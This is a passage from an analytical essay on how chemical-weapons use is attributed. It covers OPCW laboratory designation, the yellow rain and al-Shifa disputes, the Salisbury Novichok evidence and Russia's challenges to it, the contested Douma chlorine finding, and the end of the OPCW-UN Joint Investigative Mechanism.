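Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation, but it must be accredited to the usual international quality standard and pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes the October test at Lawrence Livermore, an American laboratory, where chemists had 15 days to find any suspicious compounds in six samples. Laboratories taking the tests must identify what the organisers added, if anything, without a list of possible compounds.

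To be designated, a laboratory must score at least two As and a B on its last three tests. A laboratory that falls short receives no real samples until its grades recover, and it may lose its designation altogether. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, and the OPCW had suspended four, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The published grades show that the four were laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, each of which had scored a C or a D since 2024. Russia and China have two laboratories each on the list, and Iran has one. Both Russian laboratories got an A on every test they took between 2023 and 2025.

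This makes it hard for Moscow to call the network a Western club. But the Director-General chooses the laboratories for each case and does not name them, so an accused state can't check whether its rivals' laboratories did all the work. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that confidentiality protects the laboratories' independence, and a publicly named laboratory would be easier to threaten or hack.

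### Yellow rain

Two American accusations from before Salisbury show why these steps matter. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. For years Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages, after which people sickened and died. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. American officials accused the Soviet Union of using the poisons in Afghanistan and supplying them to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. Haig's evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce.

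The American case had more evidence behind it than a single leaf. Many witnesses in three countries told broadly similar stories. Mirocha also found the toxins in blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks, and Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed the declassified records and argued that, taken together, they supported the refugees' accounts.

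The case against the yellow rain allegations began when British and Australian government scientists examined the yellow spots under microscopes and saw pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, took up the question with Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, and Thomas Seeley, who studied bees at Yale. The grains came from local plants that insects pollinate, and they were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it. Asian honeybees leave the nest in large groups to defecate and can cover the ground with yellow drops. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley stood under such a shower in Thailand. Chinese scientists had reached the same conclusion years earlier, after yellow rain fell on Jiangsu province in 1976.

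American officials replied that Soviet chemists might have added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. This would explain why pollen was present but not why it was hollow. Laboratory tests also weakened the toxin evidence. The US Army's own laboratory found no trichothecenes in dozens of later samples, and Porton Down found none in the samples it examined.

Refugees or guerrillas typically carried the leaves out by hand for days or weeks before an American official saw them. Nobody could document where a leaf had been, and mould can grow on damp leaves. There were too few control samples from parts of the forest with no reported attacks, so nobody knew how much toxin to expect there naturally. Mirocha's laboratory worked without the OPCW's system of blanks, so nobody can now tell whether the positive results came from a weapon, natural mould or an error. UN experts who investigated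 the charges in 1982 could neither prove them nor rule them out.

The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots but not for the deaths, and the Hmong were certainly under armed attack at the time. Some refugees may have blamed the spots for illnesses that had other causes, or some other chemical may have been involved. The US government never withdrew the charge. Still, Haig had accused the Soviet Union of using a particular class of toxins, and the physical evidence for that is poor.

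### Soil from al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The Clinton administration said the plant was involved in making VX, a nerve agent. Its main public evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had secretly collected near the plant. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a compound used to make VX, in the sample.

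Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, later defended the decision. EMPTA has hardly any known commercial use, so finding any in Khartoum was alarming. Officials also cited intelligence about contacts between people at the plant and Iraq's VX programme, and about Osama bin Laden's money in Sudanese military industry. They feared another attack within days or weeks, and al-Qaeda was trying to get chemical weapons, so waiting for courtroom evidence might have taken too long.

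The sample was not strong enough evidence for the conclusion drawn from it. One agent collected it, one laboratory analysed it, and the US government released neither the soil nor the laboratory's data. Sudan had no portion of the sample to test. Some chemists suggested that the laboratory might have mistaken a similar compound, such as a pesticide, for EMPTA. Even a correct result would have shown only that EMPTA was in soil near the plant, not that anyone had made it inside.

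The factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, to test samples from the site. Tullius found no trace of EMPTA. That result is also weak, because he collected the samples after the missiles and the fire, and Idris was paying him. A neutral team with a right to split samples might have settled the matter. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the treaty provides for the OPCW to help the UN Secretary-General in such cases.

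The United States had frozen Idris's bank accounts, and it released them in 1999 when he sued. The 9/11 Commission later judged that criticism of the al-Shifa evidence probably helped make American leaders more hesitant to strike at bin Laden. A government that acts on a sample nobody else can test may have more trouble convincing others, including its own officials, of its next accusation.

### Salisbury after the laboratory reports

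The Salisbury samples did not have these weaknesses. In its summary of 12 April 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found that it had harmed all three patients and contained almost no impurities. The chemical's name appeared only in the classified report, which every member state could read. The OPCW did not identify who made the chemical, where it was made, or who used it, because Britain had asked only what it was.

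On 30 June two more people, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley, fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died. Police found a bottle in Rowley's house. In September a second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) identified its contents as the same agent, 97–98% pure. The OPCW could not say whether both poisonings involved the same batch, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather.

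Purity made the agent's origin harder to determine. Impurities are often the best chemical clue to how somebody made a weapon. OPCW (2024) explained that by-products from one mustard attack showed that the makers had used an improvised method, which helped investigators identify the perpetrators. A nearly pure agent provides much less of this information. It suggests that a capable laboratory made it, but several countries have such laboratories.

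Russia first attacked the evidence by pointing to a different substance. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to be quoting a confidential report by the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. He said that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating drug once in Western arsenals, and the chemical it is made from. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, Lavrov argued that BZ better fitted the patients' symptoms and asked why the OPCW had left the finding out. If the claim had been true, it would have supported a serious charge that the OPCW had suppressed evidence.

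OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü answered four days later in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The OPCW's own chemists had put the BZ precursor, known as 3Q, into the control sample. Two laboratories had found and reported it, and it had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. Lavrov had presented a successful quality check as evidence of a cover-up. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, the Swiss delegation added that a Spiez report would not have contained the language Lavrov claimed to be quoting.

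Outsiders seem to have had no way to check Üzümcü's answer, however. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because the reports could reveal which laboratories wrote them. Spiez told Russian media that its contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). If the OPCW had left a sealed description of the control with a neutral party before sending out the samples, it could have proved its point without identifying any laboratory.

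It is unclear how Lavrov learned about 3Q. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, raised the possibility that Russia was hacking the laboratories. In October the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers on 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, with Wi-Fi interception equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had train tickets to Switzerland. Russia called the trip routine. The incident does not show how Lavrov got the information, but it supports the OPCW's case for keeping its laboratories' names secret.

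Russia also attacked the process. On 4 April it had asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to back a joint British-Russian investigation. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority but got six votes, with 15 against and 17 abstentions, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018). Canada called it a time-wasting manoeuvre. More members abstained than voted for either side, so the vote did not show strong support for Britain's case.

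Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wrote in the *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* that Russia would accept no findings, British or international, unless its experts took part in every procedure and saw the full laboratory reports and the police files. The request for the laboratory reports was reasonable, since good chemists could have used them to check the result. The other demands would have given the government under suspicion access to an ongoing criminal investigation into what its own officers might have done.

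Nebenzia also suggested that somebody had injected the agent into a victim's blood shortly before the OPCW took its sample. This exploited the lack of a custody record for the 17 days before the team arrived. There was no evidence for it, and it would not explain the agent in the environmental samples.

Russia's best argument was about the chemical's origin. The OPCW had not traced it to Russia, and Porton Down had also said that it could not establish the precise source. A note attached to Nebenzia's letter added that the compound had been in an American reference database since 1998, with data from a US Army laboratory, so Americans must have made some. These points were fair, and they meant that identifying the poison could not prove who had used it. But the note also conceded the identification by describing the substance in the OPCW's report as a member of the Novichok family. Elsewhere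 in the same letter, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW insisted that the report did not mention Novichok. In November 2019 the OPCW's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

Britain's case that Russia was responsible rested on other evidence from the start. On 12 March 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May called Russian responsibility "highly likely" because Russia had made such agents before, had a record of state assassinations and saw some defectors as legitimate targets. Those were reasons for suspicion, but a government trying to frame Russia could have used them too. Later evidence was much better. About 250 detectives went through thousands of hours of security footage and took more than 1,400 statements, according to McLeish. In September prosecutors charged two men travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan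 Boshirov, and May told parliament that both were officers of the GRU, the agency the United States also blames for Olympic Destroyer. The investigative group Bellingcat then published what it said were their real names.

Police also reported traces of Novichok in the London hotel room where the two men had stayed. This is the most important chemical evidence for attribution, because it links the poison to particular people. But British police collected it, neither of the OPCW's published summaries mentions it, and it did not go through the procedure that made the other samples hard to dispute.

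On 4 December 2025 a British public inquiry under Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, published its conclusions on Sturgess's death. It found that the Novichok in the bottle most likely came from the same batch as the poison in the Skripal attack, and that Russia had produced it (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). It also found that GRU officers had carried out the attack and that President Putin had authorised it (Serjeants' Inn Chambers, *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*, 2025). Britain responded by sanctioning the entire GRU.

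The inquiry went further than the OPCW on the batch because it could weigh police and intelligence evidence, some of it in closed hearings, alongside the chemistry. The evidence against the GRU officers is strong, but the finding about Putin depends more on inference about how the Russian state works. Russia took no part in the inquiry and rejected its result, as it had rejected the charge in 2018. This time it could truthfully say that a British judge had decided a British accusation, partly on evidence that Russia was not allowed to see.

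## How the Douma finding was made and contested

In Douma, a Syrian town about ten kilometres from Damascus, the accused government and its ally Russia controlled the scene for most of the two weeks before OPCW inspectors got in. At Salisbury, Britain had made the accusation and controlled the scene for the 17 days before the full OPCW team arrived.

In a report dated 27 January 2023, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders on Douma on the evening of 7 April 2018, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people (OPCW, 2023). Syria and Russia maintained that rebels had staged the attack. Two former OPCW inspectors accused the organisation of suppressing evidence.

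Douma was then the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, which government forces had besieged for five years. Talks between the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam and Russian mediators broke down on 6 April, and air strikes resumed. The next evening residents reported gas at two apartment buildings, and videos from one of them showed dead men, women and children on the floors and stairs. Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the following morning. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian sites in response, before any inspector had entered Douma.

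### Two weeks to reach the buildings

Syria itself asked the OPCW to investigate. Russia's ambassador wrote the same day to pledge his help, according to OPCW (2020), a redacted interim report that Bellingcat posted online. A fact-finding mission set off for Damascus, but OPCW (2018) reported that the security situation kept it out of Douma until 21 April. It reached the second building on 25 April. Russian officers had reached Douma earlier. On 9 April, General Alexander Zorin visited the building where people had died, and Russia's defence ministry announced that its specialists had found no sign of chemical weapons.

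Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so the inspectors could only look for what it left behind. The dead were buried before the mission reached Douma, and no inspector examined a body. Photographs from 8, 11 and 21 April show that people had also disturbed the scene by turning the cylinder on the roof, removing most of its metal frame and leaving pieces of cloth. Jaysh al-Islam controlled the town until 8 April and pro-government forces controlled it afterwards. Russian military police were guarding both sites by the time the inspectors came. The identification team later called the changes to the scene immaterial. That is reasonable for conclusions based on the earliest authenticated photographs, but less so for conclusions based on objects that inspectors collected two weeks later.

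When the mission published its interim report in July 2018, laboratories had tested 29 of 129 samples and found chlorinated compounds but no nerve agent (Al-Bab, *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma*, 2018). The final report, published on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. It called the cylinders a "possible" source. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*).

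That job went to the identification team, which the OPCW's member states had created over Russian and Syrian objections. Syria never let the team in or answered its questions. In 2018 the Syrian government had moved both cylinders to what it called a secure location, for an investigation whose results it never shared. An OPCW team photographed one of them in November 2020. In July 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders in June.

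The identification team therefore worked from the mission's samples and measurements, more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and the advice of ten outside experts.

### Evidence of chlorine

The team reviewed data on 70 samples, 68 of which had already been analysed for the mission. It looked mainly for compounds that form when chlorine reacts with ordinary materials.

Concrete, paint and fabric often contain phenols, and chlorine adds atoms to them one at a time. Household bleach can add three atoms, which makes trichlorophenol. Adding a fourth, to make tetrachlorophenol, is much harder and, according to the team's chemist, takes chlorine gas at high concentration. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder and, at the second building, on a pillow cover and in paint from the wall behind the bed where the other cylinder lay. Some wood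 preservatives contain tetrachlorophenol, but always with a larger amount of a related compound, which none of these samples contained.

Wood provided a separate clue. Conifer wood exposed to chlorine gas forms bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. Both compounds turned up in a wooden support in the first building's basement and in the bed at the second building. Scientists learned of this chemical signature through the Douma investigation, so a forger in April 2018 would have had to fake something nobody had yet described.

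The compounds were also found where a heavy gas would have left them. The most heavily chlorinated ones were near the rooftop cylinder, less chlorinated ones were on the street, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much more they could absorb. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. Most of the pieces with the least capacity left came from floor level, where chlorine collects because it is 2.5 times as heavy as air.

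One weak point is the concrete from the first building that contained tetrachlorophenol. A third party collected it on 8 April, a laboratory received it only on 24 July, and the team had to reconstruct its chain of custody for the months between. The inspectors collected the samples from the second building themselves, so those samples don't have this problem. Another weak point is that the team relied on the absence of any published reaction in which bleach makes tetrachlorophenol, and reported no experiment of its own with bleach.

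Chlorine is nonetheless the best-supported part of the finding, and the accused governments came close to conceding it. In May 2019 Russia told the UN that it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine. Syria's note about the cylinders' destruction called them "two chlorine cylinders". The dispute was then mostly about how they had got to where they were found.

### The cylinders and the roofs

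Each cylinder was about 1.4 metres long. The cylinder at the first building lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole. Its valve had broken off, so the gas escaped quickly into the floors below. The other lay on a bed on the top floor of an empty building, across the room from a large hole in the ceiling. Its valve was still in place, and it was leaking slowly when the first people arrived.

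Steel bars in the broken concrete at the first building were bent inwards, as they would be after a blow from above. The paint on the cylinder there carried the imprint of a wire mesh from the roof. The cylinder's tip was white in a video from shortly after the attack and yellow by the next day. Frost would explain the change, because liquefied gas chills its container when it escapes quickly.

The team's ballistics expert then estimated how fast a cylinder would have to be moving to break through each roof. At the second building the answer was at least 50 metres per second, and 72 if the concrete was stronger than assumed. Without air resistance, a falling object's speed depends only on how far it has dropped:

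v = √(2gh)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and h is the height of the fall. The only taller building close enough to the second site rose about 16 metres above the damaged roof. A fall of 16 metres gives a speed of about 18 metres per second, which is far too slow. Engineers confirmed this by dropping a replica cylinder from that height onto a copy of the roof, which it did not penetrate. Reaching 50 metres per second takes a fall of about 127 metres, or roughly 140 allowing for air resistance and the cylinder's shape.

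One cylinder landed nose down and the other almost flat. Another expert simulated nearly 80,000 trajectories and found that tiny differences at release could account for this. In two simulated drops from 175 metres at the same forward speed, changing the starting angle by four degrees turned a flat landing into a nose-down one. But a model this sensitive could fit almost any landing position, so it shows only that an air drop was possible. The impact speed is better evidence of an air drop, since nobody has suggested another way for a 300-kilogram object to reach it.

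### Whose helicopter

Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. The team obtained flight observation data from a source it did not name. The data showed five Mi-8 or Mi-17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Dumayr is 32 kilometres from Douma, about eight minutes' flight at top speed, and none of the other six bases within range was active at that hour. The Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had their own squadron of these helicopters at Dumayr.

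Only Syria and Russia were flying over Douma that evening, and both used this type of helicopter. The team attributed the flights to Syria because it had no conclusive information that anyone else operated them, and because it had already found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on Ltamenah and Saraqib. This evidence is less direct than the evidence about the roofs, but Syria and Russia could hardly use that weakness to contest the finding, since the only other possible operator was Russia.

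The team also listed what it could not prove. It did not know whether one helicopter had dropped both cylinders or two had dropped one each. It couldn't link a reported radio call sign to the attack. Two sources said that the commander of the Tiger Forces had asked for chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. It named no one as having given the order. In OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks* (2023), the team's head said that the team was not a court and could not rule on whether Syria had broken the treaty.

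### Testing the staging claim

In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister said that his government had "irrefutable evidence" that the Douma attack was staged. In January 2022 the OPCW asked Russia for any information that might help identify the perpetrators. Russia offered no evidence and repeated its claim that the OPCW's investigation team was unlawful. The investigators had to work out for themselves how the attack could have been staged, and they tested several scenarios.

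| Rival explanation | How the team tested it | What the test left open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody spread bleach at the scene | Compared the compounds and their distribution with what a gas would leave | No experiment with bleach |
| Somebody brought in bodies from elsewhere | Checked images for wounds, and used the stiffness of the bodies to estimate the time of death | No examination of the bodies |
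| Shelling made the holes and somebody placed the cylinders in them | Looked for blast damage and signs of manual digging, and modelled the impacts | The team could not visit the sites |
| Somebody dropped a cylinder from a taller building | Measured nearby buildings and dropped a replica from 16 metres | Very little |
| Rebels fired the cylinders from an improvised cannon | Compared the cylinders' fixed fins with how such cannons work | Only a far larger cannon, of which there is no trace |

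The team inferred that the victims had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out in the early hours of 8 April. This rules out corpses from an earlier battle, but does not by itself exclude people who had died elsewhere the previous afternoon.

A larger problem with the staging theory is that many separate things would have had to go right. Someone would have had to carry two assemblies of nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs in two buildings, in a crowded town under heavy shelling, without anyone filming it or coming forward. They would also have had to produce the right chemical pattern in places they could not have known inspectors would sample.

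Syria had also said that rebels were making chemical weapons in a warehouse. The mission inspected it and found materials for explosives. It also found a yellow cylinder, which the inspectors did not sample for safety reasons, so nobody established what was in it. Unlike the other two cylinders, it had no metal frame and still had its protective cap.

Russia's best technical objection was that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, while the finding requires a drop from below 1,000 metres. In the earlier Ltamenah case, the team had suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk. It replied that the Ltamenah attack took place by day and the Douma attack after sunset, and that pilots and military analysts considered a low flight feasible. The reply is plausible, but the team published no altitude readings and neither Russia nor Syria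 gave it flight records, so the altitude remains an inference from the damage.

### The engineering assessment

Much of the critics' case came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. The mission's final report had not mentioned his assessment. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that the assessment dealt with responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that the identification team would consider it. The team published its answer almost four years later.

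Henderson had calculated that a cylinder dropped on the first building from 500 metres or more would go right through the roof. Because the cylinder had not done so, he concluded that somebody had put it in an existing hole. The team replied that he had given no reason for choosing 500 metres, and that his result showed only that any drop must have been from lower down. This is a good answer, and it makes the unresolved question about flying height more important.

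At the second building, he could not find a way for the damaged cylinder to have passed through the hole with its valve intact. The team's experts estimated that the cylinder and its frame were originally 167.5 centimetres long, slightly longer than the 166-centimetre hole. But the impact bent the fins and tore the tail of the frame, shortening them to about 150 centimetres, which seems to answer his objection.

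Henderson also saw no way for the cylinder to have reached the bed, which was not under the hole. The team's experts proposed that it hit the floor at low speed, turned over and bounced. As evidence, they cited a wardrobe damaged only at the top and a broken shower unit. The team called this explanation "conceivable", which is a fair description because nobody reproduced the bounce in a test. The cylinder's position is also hard to explain if the scene was staged, since a person arranging it would have had an obvious reason to leave the cylinder under the hole.

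Outsiders still cannot compare all the calculations because the OPCW has never published the three expert reports its mission commissioned on the impacts.

### The toxicologists

The other former inspector, Brendan Whelan, had worked on the mission in 2018 and helped to write its first draft report. That June, members of the mission consulted German military toxicologists, who thought that the victims' rapid and heavy frothing at the mouth did not fit chlorine, which usually takes hours to fill the lungs with fluid. In *Highly Protected*, an article for The Grayzone, a website that has long promoted the staging claim, Maté (2026) writes that the Germans ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The article, which ScheerPost reprinted (2026), also reports that Whelan's draft included their view, that senior officials prepared a replacement claiming evidence of chemical weapons use, and that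 Whelan stopped its release. The interim report that the OPCW published in July 2018 left out the Germans' opinion.

The identification team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist with no previous role in the case, who found them consistent with a sudden, very large dose. The team put the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and noted that anything above 400 can kill within minutes. In two computer models of the building, gas entering from the roof would have cut off the stairs from the third floor in about 20 seconds and from the second in about a minute, which may explain why people did not escape. Survivors also said that some people had climbed towards the cylinder, because residents had learned to go up during gas attacks.

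This is a reasonable explanation for deaths that looked too fast for chlorine, but it is not a reply to the Germans, whom the team never mentions in its discussion of symptoms. The team listed constricted pupils among the victims' symptoms without explaining how chlorine would cause them. It acknowledged that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine and that its conclusion depended on combining them with the other evidence.

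In a June 2018 email that WikiLeaks later published, Whelan also objected that a draft referred to high levels of chlorinated compounds when the laboratories had mostly found traces, some as low as one or two parts per billion. The team responded by pointing to the particular compounds involved, their distribution and the clean control sample, but its chemistry section did not give the concentrations at issue in his complaint.

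If the toxicologists were right, the deaths of 43 people without visible wounds in one building still need an explanation. The critics have suggested that rebels killed them but have not produced evidence of how.

### The inquiry and the tribunal

On 6 February 2020 Arias presented the results of an inquiry into the leaks. It concluded that both men had deliberately breached confidentiality. It also found that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, which he disputed, and that Whelan had never gone to Douma and had left the OPCW before most of the analysis. Arias said the two were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

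The inquiry examined who had leaked documents, not whether the organisation had been right to leave out the German opinion. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, to speak at the Security Council in support of the inspectors. Other members voted to stop him, which denied Russia a platform but gave it a new grievance.

In 2026 an employment tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Whelan compensation. According to Maté, the organisation also acknowledged for the first time that it had withheld the toxicologists' assessment. Supporters of the staging theory treated this as vindication. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a post on Al-Bab, a blog that has argued against that theory for years, disagreed. Al-Bab is right that a ruling on how an employer treated an employee cannot establish what happened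 in Douma. But the acknowledgement supports part of what Whelan had said about the drafting.

### After the Assad government fell

After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024, witnesses in Douma began to speak freely. Two doctors and an emergency responder who had treated victims said security officials had summoned them to Damascus in 2018 and made them deny that there had been a chemical attack. One of the doctors, Hassan Oyoun, said his interrogator had a gun on the table pointing at him, according to The New Arab's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*. Al-Monitor's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024) reported that the three then had to repeat their answers on camera, supposedly for a committee working with the OPCW, and that state television broadcast an edited version.

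Others gave similar accounts. Tawfik Diab, who lost his wife, four children and other relatives, spoke openly to NPR in *Syrians can finally tell their stories about Assad's chemical attacks* (Michigan Public, 2024). Hassan Diab was 11 when Russia presented him to diplomats and reporters in The Hague as proof that the attack was fake. In October 2026, Lucas (2026) interviewed him in *Now and Then* under a headline saying that he had to lie.

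These accounts do more to weaken the claim that the attack was staged than to strengthen the finding. People who speak under a new government may also want to please it, but the three medics' stories agree, and the identification team had reported signs of intimidation in 2023. Their evidence explains why some witnesses denied the attack, but it does not show whose helicopter it was. The team had also already acknowledged that dust from the bombing could have caused some of the milder cases in the hospital.

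Access to Syria's weapons programme has improved greatly. Since 2025 the new government has let inspectors into more suspected sites and handed over more than 10,000 documents (Arms Control Association, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*). In 2026 inspectors found a cache of undeclared weapons, including rockets like those that killed some 1,400 people with sarin in Ghouta in 2013 (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a significant change in circumstances (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

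Little of this bears directly on Douma. The cache shows that Assad's declarations to the OPCW were false, which makes his government's other denials less credible, but it does not concern chlorine cylinders. The former colonel whom Syria arrested in July 2026 faces allegations about sarin attacks in 2013 and 2017, according to Ynet's *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026). Abdulghany (2026) argued in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should bring chemical weapons charges only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For Douma, they would need to establish the chain of command, which the OPCW could not do. Squadron logs or orders from Dumayr would be the most useful documents, if they survive, but none seem to have become public. The OPCW does not appear to have issued a new finding on Douma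 since 2023.

The Syrian state has changed sides in practice. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from the state news agency that once carried Assad's denials, attributes the undeclared weapons to "the ousted regime" and reports that the government is seeking accountability for them. It is less clear whether Damascus has formally withdrawn its earlier letters claiming the attack was staged. Russia does not seem to have changed its position.

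### Refused access and dissent inside the inspectorate

Syria's refusal to grant access hurt the OPCW's investigation more than it hurt Syria. With access, investigators could have compared the cylinders' valves and serial numbers with other stock, and flight records could have shown who was flying and how high. The OPCW published a finding without this evidence, but it took almost five years, and Russia could then attack the gaps that Syria's refusal had created. An innocent government might also refuse access, to protect military secrets or because it considers the investigators hostile, so refusal alone is only weak evidence of guilt. It is stronger evidence in this case because Syria had promised to preserve the cylinders for its own investigation and produced neither the investigation nor, in the end, the cylinders.

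The disagreement among inspectors did more avoidable damage. It is normal for specialists to disagree about a case with no bodies and a disturbed scene. But the OPCW kept the dissenting views out of its reports, so people learned of them through leaks, with no reply alongside, and it looked like a cover-up. The team's 2023 answer to Henderson takes up about six pages and is convincing on two of his three main points. The OPCW could have commissioned a similar answer in 2019. It could still publish the German toxicologists' assessment with a reply from its own expert, so that other toxicologists could judge the one major objection the OPCW has never directly addressed.

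## Who has the right to make a finding, and by what standard

Russia and Syria also disputed the Douma finding on legal grounds, arguing that the OPCW's identification team had no right to make findings at all. An accused government can make this argument without technical experts and before it has seen any evidence. In the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), the record of a meeting on 7 February, Vassily Nebenzia says that Russia rejects anything the team has issued or will issue.

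Russia had not always objected to outsiders naming culprits. In 2015 it helped to create a body for that purpose.

### The joint investigation of 2015 to 2017

In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, on the initiative of the United States and Russia. The new body's job was to name culprits, which the OPCW's fact-finding mission could not do. UNODA (2020) called this a "unique undertaking".

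The three people who led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, from Argentina, Albania and Germany, had to write their own rules. The Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) set out three levels of evidence: overwhelming, substantial and sufficient. "Sufficient" meant credible and reliable enough to support a finding. The leaders could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and fighting kept investigators away from many of the sites they needed to visit. They also accepted the fact-finding mission's evidence without checking its sources or methods, so any flaw in the mission's investigation could carry over into their own.

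The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism began with nine incidents in Syria from 2014 and 2015. By October 2016 it had blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard attack, and had made no finding on the other five. A year later it blamed the government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun of 4 April 2017, and Islamic State for a second mustard attack. It used the same methods to find against two enemies in one war, which is decent evidence that it was not working for either.

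Russia disputed only the findings against its ally, the Syrian government. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior foreign ministry official, told TASS that these accusations rested entirely on witnesses from the armed opposition and its sympathisers. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, complained that Russia thought the investigators did good work until they blamed one of its friends.

Their mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member, and in the last four weeks the Council voted on an extension four times:

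| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One more year (American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One more year (Russian draft, which Bolivia took over) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Thirty more days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia vetoed the first, second and fourth proposals. Bolivia voted with it each time and China abstained.

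In October Nebenzia objected to the timing. The Khan Shaykhun report was due in two days, and he wanted to read it before deciding on an extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. He promised that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence" of guilt. Uruguay's ambassador replied that a late renewal in 2016 had stopped the work for months, and that investigators needed to know whether they would have jobs. The British ambassador objected that Russia was linking the mandate to the report. This was the better objection, because investigators who know that their jobs depend on what they conclude are not independent.

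By November the report had come out, and Russia wanted major changes to the investigators' methods. Some of its criticisms were serious. A chemist and former UN inspector defended the vetoes in the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism*, arguing that the report left out contradictory interviews and relied on videos whose data could have been altered. Egypt, which had voted for renewal in October, also wanted the investigators to visit attack sites and collect their own samples.

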